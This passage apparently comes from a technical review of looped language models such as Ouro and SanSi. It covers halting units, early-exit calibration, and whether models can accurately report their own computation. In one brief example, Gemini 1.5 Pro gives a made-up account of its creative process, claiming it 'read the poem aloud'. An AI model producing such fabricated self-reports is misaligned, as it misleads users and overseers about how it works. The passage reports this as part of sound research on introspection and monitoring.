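One of Pagadala's exploratory results comes close to testing whether the halting signal adds information. On development data, the probe's advantage over Ouro's unit was 0.053 with the halting signal among its inputs and 0.021 without it, so the signal seems to have added something to the probe's measures of confidence and entropy. But the probe was predicting whether the answer would change, and a wrong answer can also stay the same. Olszowiec and colleagues cite work on Huginn and Ouro which found that agreement with the final answer and correctness are distinct properties of a loop.

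### Do the internal states predict errors beyond confidence?

No one seems to have published the full test on a trained halting unit. Kirin (2026) came closest in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, testing probes on the internal states of a 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro model that had been further trained with reinforcement learning. The model had to decide, in synthetic logic problems, whether a statement was true, false or unknown given some facts and rules.

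In one version, the probe read the states up to the line where the model gives its final answer. Across 680 questions, a baseline of answer length and the model's confidence in its tokens gave an AUROC of 0.652, and adding the internal states raised this to 0.763. The gain was still 0.106 after Kirin added prompt length and the number of proof steps to the baseline. But on 599 new questions, the gain with those controls was only 0.032, and its interval included zero.

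Kirin also tested whether the states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, predicted success. On these answers, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. Token confidence is a weak baseline here because it measures the model's confidence in its opening words, not in an answer. On a second set of 1,164 questions, a baseline that combined token confidence with six facts about the question reached 0.681. Adding the internal states raised this to 0.734, but the interval for the gain ran from −0.006 to 0.109.

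Difficulty can't explain a difference between two answers to the same question. Kirin found 73 such pairs, one answer right and one wrong, among the held-out questions. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of them, compared with 52% for the baseline. But a simple classifier given only the words of the same 48 tokens reached 75%. The states contained information that token confidence didn't capture, but an observer could have obtained about as much from the text. The same comparison was inconclusive on school mathematics problems and on the standard Thinking model.

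These results concern probes trained on correctness, whereas Kirin's one experiment with Ouro's halting unit tested efficiency. Kirin averaged the unit's signal over each prompt to decide which questions should get more loops. On 50 held-out questions, this gave no robust improvement over assigning the same mix of loop counts at random. This doesn't contradict the evidence that the unit's halting decisions are good for individual tokens, since averaging over a prompt could hide differences between tokens.

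Ordinary language models offer larger tests of the same idea, though they have no halting units:

- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added internal states to a predictor that already used information from the output. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC rose by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task where the output-based predictor was already close to perfect, the gains were 0.002 and 0.004.
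- *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) compared probes with confidence on programming problems. For one model that writes code by diffusion, filling in tokens in parallel, the probe scored 0.842 and entropy 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe scored 0.677 and confidence 0.703. The comparison was between separate predictors, so a combination might still have beaten both.
- *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that certain internal activations predict whether a model will detect its own error, even after accounting for the confidence it states in words. Interventions on those activations also restored error detection when the information about the answer had been corrupted.

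Internal states can therefore contain information about errors that common measures of confidence miss, although the gain is often small. A halting unit may not pick up that information. A probe trained on correctness can use any part of the state that indicates an error, while Ouro's halting unit has a single set of weights, trained on how much another loop helps.

A direct test of Ouro's halting unit would not require running the model again. For 20,250 development questions, Pagadala stored the answer probabilities, the halting signal and whether the answer was right after every loop. The test would compare the halting signals of right and wrong answers with the same top probability.

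## Whether stopping time predicts a right answer

Ouro's halting unit tends to stop later on questions the model gets wrong. The difference is small, and the probability the model assigns to its answer is probably a better guide to whether the answer is right. The main evidence comes from SanSi, the version of Ouro that Gan and colleagues adapted to multiple-choice decisions.

### Answers that change late

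Gan and colleagues built SanSi by freezing the weights of the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro and training a set of adapters plus a small readout for each loop. SanSi runs eight loops, twice as many as Ouro used in pretraining. Each prompt lists the options under letters and ends in "Answer:", and the model gives every option a probability after each loop. The 10,027 test items come from 59 sources and include classification, long documents, multi-step reasoning and factual knowledge. Averaged over three training runs, accuracy was 58.4% after one loop, 70.4% after three, 71.6% after four and 72.0% after eight.

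The table groups the 9,645 answerable items by the loop at which SanSi's answer settled. Confidence is the average probability the model assigned to its answer after loop 8.

| Answer settles at loop | Share of items | Right after loop 8 | Confidence after loop 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (never changes) | 56.7% | 82.2% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 68.7% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 60.1% | 71.4% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 50.7% | 64.5% |
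| 5 | 3.4% | 43.6% | 58.1% |
| 6 | 2.8% | 44.1% | 54.0% |
| 7 | 2.4% | 37.7% | 49.7% |
| 8 | 2.3% | 35.6% | 43.9% |

Answers that change late are more likely to be wrong, but late changes are rare, and about 35% of SanSi's wrong answers never changed. On the 8,879 items with a single correct option, the settling loop was a weaker predictor of correctness than confidence after loop 8, with an AUROC of 0.685 compared with 0.795.

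The model's confidence in its output gives much of the same warning as its stopping time. From the first row to the last, accuracy falls by 46.6 percentage points and confidence by 45.5. Stopping time and confidence also both miss the wrong answers that never changed. Those answers had an average confidence of 78.2%, slightly higher than the 76.3% for right answers that SanSi reached after at least one change.

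Settling is also limited as a signal because nobody can observe it while the model is running. After loop 4, an observer may know that the answer has been the same for three loops, but not whether it will change at loop 6. Gan and colleagues tested a rule that stops once the answer has stayed the same for a set number of loops, and it never beat running a fixed number of loops. Similarly, the answers in the last row of the table changed at loop 8, just before the run ended, so some of them might have changed again with more loops.

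### When Ouro's halting unit stopped

A halting unit can base its decision to stop only on the information available at the time. Gan and colleagues used Ouro's unit unchanged, without training it on their questions, and read its signal at the position of the answer. When the model stopped once the cumulative stopping probability reached 50%, it ran 4.5 loops on average and kept its full accuracy of 72.0%.

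Stopping time averaged 4.36 loops on the items SanSi got right after loop 8 and 4.81 on those it got wrong. It varied little, with 86.5% of items stopping at the fourth or fifth loop and none before the third. If the stopping times of right and wrong answers both followed bell curves with the same spread, these figures would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.67, which is close to the AUROC for settling and well below the one for confidence. The halting signals that determine the loop counts are finer and might predict right answers somewhat better.

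The unit could not predict when an answer would settle. On average, it ran for 4.22 loops on items whose answer never changed and 5.10 on items that settled at loop 4. It also ran for about five loops on items that settled at loops 6 to 8, so it stopped before their last change. This lowered accuracy only slightly, because the last loops made about as many answers wrong as they corrected.

Gan and colleagues also graded difficulty by how many of three ordinary, non-looped models answered an item correctly.

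| Other models that were right | Average loops before stopping | SanSi's accuracy after loop 1 | After loop 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 4.17 | 86.3% | 95.0% |
| Two | 4.67 | 52.3% | 77.4% |
| One | 4.85 | 28.0% | 47.1% |
| None | 4.78 | 13.8% | 19.8% |

The unit ran almost as long on the items that none of the other models solved as on those that one of them solved. If it allocated loops purely by their benefit, runs should be longest in the second row, where accuracy rises by 25 points, and shortest in the last row, where it rises by only 6. Wu and colleagues found something similar for individual tokens, where stopping time followed the remaining error more closely than the improvement. The comparison is imperfect because Ouro's unit learned from changes in prediction loss, which can fall without making the answer right.

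The model also ran more loops on problems that needed longer chains of reasoning. One task used liar chains, which are series of statements about who is lying. In a second, the model had to track one object as people swapped objects. Gan and colleagues trained a separate set of adapters for each task on problems of up to eight steps, then tested on problems of up to sixteen.

| Steps required | Liar chains: loops | Liar chains: accuracy | Object swaps: loops | Object swaps: accuracy |
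|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 99.7% | 2.8 | 99.4% |
| 4 | 4.8 | 100.0% | 3.8 | 88.6% |
| 8 | 6.5 | 90.6% | 4.8 | 75.3% |
| 16 | 7.7 | 60.3% | 6.2 | 50.8% |

Accuracy was measured after all eight loops, and guessing would give 50% on liar chains and 20% on object swaps. As liar chains went from one step to four, stopping time rose by more than one loop although the model made almost no errors, so in that range it tracked the number of steps required rather than mistakes. A stopping time of 4.8 loops corresponded to perfect accuracy on four-step liar chains but only 75.3% on eight-step object swaps. A monitor that treated long runs as suspect would therefore need a different cutoff for each task. The halting unit may also be responding partly to length, since items with more steps are longer.

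The unit's behaviour may not carry over to other versions of Ouro either. In tests by Olszowiec and colleagues, noise made the larger Ouro model's unit stop fewer tokens and made that model's predictions more confident and more stable. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, strong noise instead increased the share of tokens on which the unit's signal exceeded 0.5 at the fourth loop, from 44–47% with little or no noise to 55–72%.

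### Unanswerable questions are not hopeless inputs

If halting is only a decision about how much computation to use, a network should stop early on inputs where more loops cannot improve the answer. SanSi's test set includes 382 unanswerable items, which are questions whose key evidence is missing. One asks whether an applicant meets an age requirement, but Gan and colleagues removed the sentence giving the applicant's age. Ouro's unit ran for 5.0 loops on these items, compared with 4.5 on answerable ones.

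This is consistent with the spending view, in which a question is hopeless only if further loops would not lower the loss. Here they did lower it. Gan and colleagues trained SanSi to spread its probability evenly over the options when the evidence is missing, so the loss falls as the model moves away from a definite answer. On the age question, its probability for "yes" fell from 97% after one loop to 72% after two and 58% after eight. Across all the unanswerable items, the share that got a definite answer fell from 27.1% after one loop to 17.5% after eight. A model may need to search for the missing sentence before it can detect that the sentence is absent.

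The spending view does not fully explain the long runs, though. Most of the improvement came at the second loop, which brought the share of definite answers down to 19.1%. After four loops it was 18.1%, so the extra half loop the unit gave these items made almost no difference. The unit learned to stop on ordinary text, so training had not taught it that an even spread was the goal here. It may have responded to unresolved competition between the options, which in ordinary text often means that another loop will help.

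Graves's ID numbers, on which the network spent no extra steps, are closer to truly hopeless inputs, because the network may have been able to tell from the preceding tag that the digits were unpredictable. But an unanswerable question looks like an answerable one until the model has searched for an answer. The halting unit will therefore stop early, as the mathematics predicts, only if it can recognize that an input is hopeless, and SanSi's results suggest that it often can't.

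Longer runs on unanswerable questions could help a monitor, but a difference of half a loop is a weak signal. Confidence is a much better one. After eight loops, it distinguished items that included their key evidence from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.935, up from 0.835 after one loop.

### Confidence rises on wrong answers too

The extra loops improved SanSi's detection of its own errors much less. From the first loop to the eighth, average confidence rose from 76.9% to 86.9% on right answers and from 56.7% to 66.0% on wrong ones, so the gap between them hardly changed. The AUROC for separating right from wrong answers rose only from 0.760 to 0.795. After eight loops, one in five wrong answers still had a confidence of at least 90%.

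Calibration was best at loop 3. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.105 to 0.082 over the first three loops, while accuracy rose faster than confidence. The error then rose to 0.093 by loop 8, because confidence kept rising after most answers had settled. This fits Olszowiec and colleagues' finding that later loops mostly strengthen a choice the model has already made. The best loop also depends on the questions. Between loops 1 and 8, the ECE rose from 0.053 to 0.149 on harder or reworded versions of the training tasks, but fell from 0.156 to 0.092 on sources SanSi had not seen in training.

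Averaging the probabilities from all eight loops halved the ECE, to 0.044, with almost no change in accuracy, so the confidence scores matched actual accuracy more closely. They were no better at picking out wrong answers, as the AUROC stayed about the same, at 0.790.

Someone who accepts only the model's most confident answers still benefits from more loops, because the model makes fewer errors overall. Averaged over every possible confidence cutoff, the error rate on accepted answers fell from 22.0% after one loop to 10.9% after eight.

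In SanSi, confidence was better than Ouro's unit at finding errors but worse at deciding when to stop. A rule that stopped at 90% confidence used 4.8 loops on average and reached 70.9% accuracy, below the 71.6% from running four loops every time. Ouro's unit did better than both the confidence rule and the fixed four loops. Le and colleagues warn that neither confidence nor stability guarantees a correct prediction, and they recommend measuring accuracy separately.

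### Guarantees of agreement with the full model

Researchers on early exits in ordinary, non-looped networks ran into the same distinction some years earlier. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, introduced a method called CALM, which lets a language model output a token from an intermediate layer once a confidence score passes a threshold. They wanted a guarantee that stopping early would not do much harm, and offered two versions:

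- *Textual consistency*: on average, the early-exit text differs from the full model's text by at most a chosen tolerance δ.
- *Risk consistency*: on average, the early-exit text scores at most δ worse than the full model's text when compared with reference answers.

CALM finds a threshold by starting with a strict one and lowering it step by step. At each step, it runs a statistical test on calibration examples, and it keeps the last threshold that passes. In the experiments, the guarantee held with 95% probability over the choice of calibration examples. With a risk tolerance of 0.05, an eight-layer decoder used 1.73 layers per token to summarize news articles, and generation was about 3.5 times as fast.

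Both guarantees are relative to the full model. If the full model is wrong on 30% of questions and the tolerance is two percentage points, the early-exit model may be wrong on up to 32%. An early exit that repeats the full model's mistake counts as a success under textual consistency. Risk consistency uses reference answers, but it limits only the additional error. Neither guarantee applies to an individual answer.

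CALM also included a small linear classifier, much like a halting unit. Schuster and colleagues trained it to predict whether the current layer's preferred token matched the final layer's, so stopping on a confident wrong token counted as a good decision if the final layer would repeat it. The classifier needed more layers than a rule based on the gap between the top two output probabilities, but it took less computation to evaluate.

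Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, extended such guarantees to image classification, image generation and other tasks, often with only about 100 calibration examples. They acknowledge that their measures of risk are "quite agnostic" to how well the network actually performs. The method also assumes that later exits are better on average, though not necessarily on every input. By loop 8, for example, SanSi had changed 21.0% of its first answers from wrong to right and 7.3% from right to wrong.

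### Why a good stopping signal can be badly calibrated

In *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*, Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) show why better calibration often doesn't lead to better decisions about when to exit. If no exit in a network can classify a certain image correctly, a well-calibrated network has low confidence at every exit, so a confidence threshold sends the image through the whole network without producing a correct answer.

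They define the ideal decision differently. The network should stop if its current answer is right, or if no later exit would be right. They then measure how well a score predicts this decision, using the AUROC for separating inputs on which the network should stop from those on which it should continue. They also train a small add-on network to predict the decision from the output probabilities at the current and earlier exits. The results below are for MSDNet, an image classifier with several exits, on a standard set of images in 100 classes.

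| Version | Accuracy at a quarter of full computation | Average ECE | AUROC for the ideal stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.4% | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| Calibrated | 71.9% | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| With the add-on network | 73.3% | 0.15 | 0.86 |

Calibration nearly eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) but improved accuracy by only half a point. The add-on network improved accuracy by almost two points, despite a much higher ECE. In another test, Kubaty and colleagues made a calibrated network overconfident, and its trade-off between computation and accuracy improved.

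Their ideal decision is to stop both on inputs the network has already solved and on inputs that more computation would not help it solve. PonderNet's loss also treats these two cases alike. Even a perfect stopping signal of this kind would be a poor error detector. After loop 4, 71.2% of SanSi's answers to answerable items were right, and only 4.0% were wrong answers that loop 8 would correct. A unit that identified that 4.0% perfectly could stop all the other runs at loop 4, and about a quarter of those answers would be wrong. At the final exit, no later answer is available, so the ideal decision is to stop on every input and the signal would contain no information about errors.

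One way to recover that information is to use a separate threshold for each of the two reasons for stopping. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that write out their reasoning. An upper threshold stops the model when it is confident, and a lower one makes it give up when its confidence is too low for the amount of reasoning so far. The lower threshold rises as the reasoning gets longer, because a fixed one would stop the model only if its confidence fell.

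They also define the risks by the true answer, unlike CALM. The first risk is stopping confidently on a wrong answer, and the second is giving up on a problem the model would have gone on to solve. A user who knows which threshold ended the run can decide how much to trust the answer. A rule that stops when the answer is stable does not distinguish a solved problem from a hopeless one, as Wang and colleagues point out. Adding the lower threshold consistently saved computation at the same level of risk.

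These methods need a validation set with known answers that resembles the questions the model will face. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) also makes the comparison harder by testing each stopping rule against a fixed reasoning budget that has passed the same risk test. It includes the tokens used to produce provisional answers for checking in the stopping rule's total.

### Certainty in place of a halting unit

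Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025) at Sakana AI developed the Continuous Thought Machine (CTM), which has no halting unit and no penalty on computation. The CTM processes an input over a series of internal steps, called ticks, and makes a prediction at each one. Each neuron has its own small network that processes a history of incoming signals, and the output depends on how the neurons' activity is synchronized over time.

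After every tick, the CTM computes a certainty from the output probabilities:

certainty = 1 − (entropy of the output) / ln K,

where K is the number of possible answers. Certainty is 0 when all answers are equally likely and 1 when one has all the probability. With two options at 90% and 10%, it is 0.53.

No separate part of the network learns to produce certainty, but certainty does affect training. For each example, the loss is the average of the prediction losses at two ticks, the one with the lowest loss and the one with the highest certainty. If the network is most certain at a tick where its answer is wrong, that tick contributes a large loss, and training makes that wrong answer less likely. Including the lowest-loss tick lets the network improve its best prediction at whichever tick it occurs. Training therefore links certainty to correctness more directly than the losses of ACT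 or PonderNet link their halting signals to correctness.

A user can stop the CTM once its certainty reaches a threshold. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, every image reached a certainty of 0.5 in fewer than 20 of the 50 ticks. Only about 80% reached 0.8, most of them within ten ticks. With a threshold of 0.8, the rest would run for all 50 ticks, as TRM does on a puzzle it can't solve. After about 15 ticks, choosing the most certain prediction so far was more accurate than using the latest one, so certainty helped identify better answers.

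Darlow and colleagues report very good calibration on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the CTM was better calibrated than an ordinary feed-forward network, a standard recurrent network (an LSTM) and people. But the human probabilities pool many people's guesses, so they measure how often people agreed on a label rather than how sure any one person felt.

The CTM's calibration figures also use the probability of the chosen answer averaged over ticks, not the probability at the tick where the network would stop. They therefore do not show that a certainty of 0.8 at the moment of stopping is as reliable as an average of 0.8. Averaging may explain some of the CTM's good calibration, since it alone halved SanSi's calibration error, but it probably does not explain all of it, because the LSTM also ran for 50 ticks and was still underconfident.

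## Whether a model can report its halting signal

A language model may correctly write "that took me many steps" after a long calculation without access to its own loops, because people often write this about long calculations. The sentence is a report on halting only if information about the halting reached the computation that produced the words.

### What later computation receives

A model's report on its halting signal could draw on the network state that the halting unit reads, the signal that the unit outputs, or the number of loops run. Information from each source takes a different route through the network, and the routes depend on the network's design.

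In ACT, the halting signals influence later computation because they weight the average state that the network carries to the next item. Graves's design does not pass on the number of steps. A network could learn to count them, because an extra input marks the first step for each item, but the averaging would blur the count. Suppose one number in the state counts the steps. A run with signals of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 takes three steps, with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the average count carried to the next item is 1.9. A run with signals of 0.1 and 0.9 takes two steps but gives the same average.

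In PonderNet, only the state passes to the next step, and the output is the prediction from the step where the network stops. A network that counted its steps could label its fifth prediction "5", and the label would always be right, because the network outputs that prediction only if it stops there. But the loss does not reward such labels. Banino and colleagues also suggest making one stopping decision for the whole input, in which case there is no later item to receive information about that decision.

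A model's remark about an earlier answer is harder to base on the halting signal, because the model has already finished processing that answer's tokens. When Ouro processes a later token, it can use an earlier one only through the word itself and the keys and values that each layer stored for that word at each loop. These keys and values do not include the halting signal. Kirin notes that the 2.6-billion-parameter model stores 192 key-value entries per token, one for each of the 48 layers in each of the four loops.

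| In Ouro | Where it goes | How it could affect a later word |
|---|---|---|
| State after a loop | Halting unit, output layer and, unless the token stops, the next loop | Through the keys and values stored in the next loop, or through the word |
| Halting signal | Exit rule | Only by changing which state the output layer reads, and so perhaps the word |
| Number of loops | Nowhere directly | Through the word or, if the model really skips loops, through gaps in the stored keys and values |

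Ouro's released code runs every loop and uses the halting signals only to choose which loop's state to read, so the chosen stopping time can affect later text only by changing an earlier word. If an experimenter overwrote the signals so that the code read the state from loop 2 instead of loop 4, but forced the model to output the same word, every stored key and value would stay the same. All later computation would therefore stay the same too, including any answer to a question about stopping.

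The information that determines the halting signal can reach later tokens more easily than the signal itself. The state after loop 2, which the signal depends on, also goes into loop 3, whose layers compute keys and values from it. Later tokens could get the information by attending to these, without receiving the signal. A report based on this information would tend to agree with the halting signal because both depend on the same state.

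If a token stops after loop 2, that route is unavailable. Each layer computes keys and values from its input rather than its output, so the state that triggered the stop goes only to the output layer. With the method that Mishra and colleagues used to skip loops, a later token that runs loop 3 attends to copies of the stopped token's keys and values from loop 2. A model could in principle learn to detect from this repetition that the earlier token had stopped. Ouro's training did not encourage this, because every loop ran.

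Ouro's training also did little to connect the halting unit to the model's words. Zhu and colleagues froze the language model in the second stage, so it never adapted to the final version of the signal. They also found that the smaller model scored 78.85% on school mathematics problems when it kept only the last loop's keys and values while writing, compared with 78.92% when it kept separate ones for each loop. The model therefore doesn't need a separate record of the earlier loops to answer well, but it might need one to report on them.

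### What counts as a report

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a fairly lenient standard. A model's statement about itself counts as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process connects that state or mechanism to the statement.

Comșa and Shanahan give an example of a failed self-report. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Its answer listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and included the claim that it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it could not have done. They conclude that the model was most likely imitating the way people describe their writing.

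Their example of a success concerns sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words and that the model does not receive as an input. When they asked the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents" and answered "high". The temperature had affected the judgement through the sentence. These are selected examples, and the model was not always right.

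Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, would not accept the temperature example, because anyone else could read the sentence and reach the same conclusion. Lindsey sets four requirements:

- *Accuracy*: the description is true.
- *Grounding*: the description depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different description.
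- *Internality*: the influence does not pass through text the model has already produced.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model represents the fact that it is in that state, and the description comes from this representation.

The last requirement excludes reports that translate a state directly into words. If an experimenter stimulates the part of a model that makes it say "love" and asks what it is thinking about, the model might begin "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and then produce "love" because that word has become more likely. It would not have recognized its own state before finishing the sentence.

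To test for grounding, Lindsey added patterns that represent known concepts to the internal states of Anthropic's Claude models and asked the models whether they noticed an injected thought. In one case the pattern represented text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported detecting something related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection immediately, before its own words could have revealed it. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Only the detection and the name are verifiable, and the rest of the model's description may be made up. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments provide only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation.

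*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) divides the problem differently, into privileged access (access that an outsider lacks) and second-order computation (a model representing its own processing). It applies both to an experiment by Binder and colleagues, in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. A model might do this by working out the response it would give and then describing that response, which would require privileged access but not second-order computation. On the tasks tested in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, a simple classifier that saw only the representations of the input words did as well as the models' own reports, so those reports are not evidence of privileged access.

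### "That took me many steps"

A model's statement about the "steps" it took is hard to check for accuracy because "steps" might mean the written steps of a solution, which the model can reread, or the loops it ran to produce each token, which it can't reread. A 300-token answer has 300 stopping times, one for each token. A usable claim has to specify the tokens and the comparison, for example that the model ran more loops on the token stating its answer than it usually does.

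Even a specific claim can be accurate by luck. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) found that Ouro's halting unit puts an average of 3%, 14%, 34% and 49% of the stopping probability on loops one to four when processing ordinary text. A model that always claimed to have needed three or four loops would therefore seem well informed about itself, even if it had no access to its halting signal.

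A model's report of how long it computed is grounded only if the report would change when the number of loops changed and the problem stayed the same. A model that bases its report on the difficulty of the question fails this test, because it would output "many steps" for a long multiplication whether it had run two loops or four.

The two standards give different results when a model uses its own writing to infer how many loops it ran. Ouro's larger Thinking model solves 19.0% of the competition problems in OlympiadBench with one loop and 68.6% with two. It might read its own muddled solution and infer that it had run only one loop. Comșa and Shanahan's definition would count this as introspection, because the number of loops affected the text and the text affected the inference, but Lindsey's stricter standard would not. The stricter standard is the useful one for a monitor, since another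 program could also judge the quality of the written solution.

As in the "love" example, the model's state after a difficult problem might simply make words such as "hard" and "many" more likely. The resulting sentence would depend on the state through an internal route, but the model would not have represented anything about its own processing.

### From internal states to words in looped models

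No one seems to have asked a looped language model how many loops it ran, or trained one to report the number. The closest experiments test whether looped models can report other internal information in words.

In *Loop as a Bridge*, Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) started from the idea that a looped model might use its later loops to inspect the states from its earlier ones. They had four versions of Ouro, with one to eight loops, judge whether a response was safe and whether a mathematical answer was right. They compared the model's stated verdict with that of a linear probe trained on its internal states, using 16,000 examples for each task.

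With more loops, the model's stated verdicts generally became more accurate, while the probe slowly became less accurate. The gap between them narrowed partly because the internal states became less informative to the probe.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about self-assessment, because Ouro was checking mathematical answers written by a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. Ouro's checking could improve because its mathematics improved, without any new access to its own states. Half of the settings also used more than the four loops used in most of Ouro's training.

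The decline in the probe's accuracy may be specific to these tasks or to the layer that Chen and colleagues read, four-fifths of the way through the stack. Kirin trained probes on Ouro to pick the best of several finished answers and found the opposite trend. A probe on an early layer picked a best answer 40% of the time after the first loop, 56% after the second and 63% after the third, compared with 28% by chance.

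In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues injected 50 concepts into Ouro's states, following Lindsey's method. They varied the loop of injection and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. Detection, corrected for false alarms, improved as the model ran more loops and was better for concepts injected near the end. But the model got better at naming the concept only when the injection was in the final loop, and running more loops after an earlier injection did not help.

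This suggests that a model would have trouble reporting its halting signal, because much of the relevant information arises before the final loop. For example, the change from the first loop to the second might show that an answer settled early. To report that, the model would have to carry the information to the end of its computation.

#### What survives from one loop to the next

Wang and Reid used a tool called the Jacobian lens to study how concepts pass between loops. The lens translates internal states into words by measuring how a small change to an internal state would, on average, change a later state. For each word, it also gives a direction in the state that an experimenter can strengthen, remove or swap for another. They compared the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro with Huginn and with Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer.

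Two of their results appear to conflict. In the "verbal report" test, they replaced a concept the model was about to express with another. The new concept was among the model's five most probable words in 80% of cases for Ouro, 98% for Huginn and 69% for Qwen. In the "introspection" test, they injected a concept unrelated to what the model was computing. It became Ouro's most probable answer in 31% of cases. In Huginn, none of 97 concepts reached the top 100 words, and Qwen also failed.

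The first test shows that changing the content of an answer changes the answer. That satisfies grounding but is close to the direct translation that Lindsey excludes. The second test is the better comparison because the halting signal is not something the model is about to say, and Ouro's 31% is the most encouraging result for a looped model. Wang and Reid link Ouro's success to its training, which scores the prediction after every loop. But the three models also differ in size, data and architecture, so comparing them can't establish that the training is the cause.

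Wang and Reid's results on Ouro's loop boundaries suggest an obstacle. One prompt asked about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. The lens showed only words such as "boots" and "footwear" in the first loop, but in the second it showed "Italy", which was not in the prompt. The concept of Italy was present in both the second and third loops, but the lens could not trace it from one to the other. Wang and Reid conclude that each loop converts its results into a form the output layer can read, and that the next loop rebuilds the concepts it needs.

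Interventions support this account. Replacing an intermediate concept in loops 2, 3 and 4 changed the answer accordingly in 38% of trials, but replacing it in loop 2 alone did so in only 21%. Removing a single concept from loop 2 changed none of 42 correct answers. Removing ten directions at once left only six of the 42 intact, so the later loops can repair a small change but not a large one.

Later loops can rebuild "Italy" because the prompt implies it. The prompt doesn't imply how many loops have run or how quickly an answer settled, so the model would have to preserve this information across the boundary. It might do so without the lens detecting it, because the lens responds only to content that affects the next word, and a loop count wouldn't affect the next word until someone asked about it. Wang and Reid note the same limitation for words that a model is only holding in memory.

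#### A signal that the model may not use

Kirin's probes could predict from Ouro's early reasoning whether its answer would be right, although facts about the question, combined with token confidence, did about as well on the second set of questions. Kirin's term for this information is "operational proto-introspection". The first word means that the test for having the information is whether a probe can read it from the states, and "proto" means that there is no evidence of the model using it. Kirin never asked the model to predict its own success, so the results don't show that it can't.

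Later checks suggest that part of the signal may have come from the probe detecting that the model was moving quickly towards a conclusion. In 78% of the pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier. The probe scored the right answer higher in 76% of those pairs, but in only 52% of the others. A language model trained to read the same words did about as well as the probe, so signs of an early conclusion were probably visible in the text.

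Kirin also used the probe's findings to try to change the model's behavior. It tested seven ways of choosing a direction and adding it to the internal states, and none consistently changed how often the model succeeded. This is only weak evidence that the model does not use the information, because the evaluations were small and a direction that predicts an outcome often does not control it.

Other work gives little reason to expect good reports from models of Ouro's size. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested eight ordinary open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and did not find that they could report changes imposed on their internal states. Most of the tests intervened at only one location and one strength. They are also weak evidence about ordinary processing, since a model that fails to report an artificial disturbance might still have access to states that occur naturally.

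### Reports of time and thinking length

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four ordinary models (GPT-5, GPT-4o and two smaller open models) to estimate in advance how many seconds they would take on each of 68 tasks. GPT-5's median estimate was about six times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was nearly four times. Their estimates tended to rise with the actual durations, with correlations of 0.55 for GPT-5 and 0.35 for GPT-4o. The two smaller models' estimates showed no significant correlation.

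A model could achieve a correlation of 0.55 without self-knowledge, by judging how hard a task sounds. Garikaparthi therefore chose 11 pairs in which the task labelled harder took less time. GPT-5 identified the slower task in only two of them, which suggests that it relied on apparent difficulty. The other three models were close to chance, and 11 pairs is a small sample.

Asking the models how long a task had taken, after they had completed it, did not make their estimates more accurate. GPT-4o estimated an average of 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that had taken 19. After completing two tasks, the models were also no better at judging which had taken longer.

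However, seconds are harder to estimate than loops. They depend on the hardware, the other requests in the batch and the network connection, none of which the model can observe. Loops are part of the model's own computation, so a model that fails to estimate seconds might still be able to learn to report loops.

The length of a written chain of thought is easier for a model to report, because the model can see its own earlier tokens. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) asks models which of two responses took longer to generate, and sorts their explanations by whether they mention timing or the length of the text. When generation speed is constant, the longer response took more time, so a model can answer correctly from the visible text alone.

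A model's states can also contain a forecast of how long it will think. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a linear probe can predict the number of reasoning tokens from the model's states on the question alone, before reasoning begins. Strengthening or weakening a particular direction in those states changes the number, so the forecast is connected to the mechanism that sets the length. The forecast is closer to a halting signal than Garikaparthi's seconds are, but it was read with a probe and not from the model's own words.

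Outside predictors can also estimate how long a model reasons. *Fuel Gauge* (2026) proposes that the question alone is enough to predict the length of a chain of thought. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes training a model to estimate how many hidden reasoning tokens another model used, given only the problem, the solution and their lengths. Its prompt includes the rule that more complex problems generally require more tokens. A model's report of how long it thought is therefore evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the estimate of such a predictor.

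### A direct test

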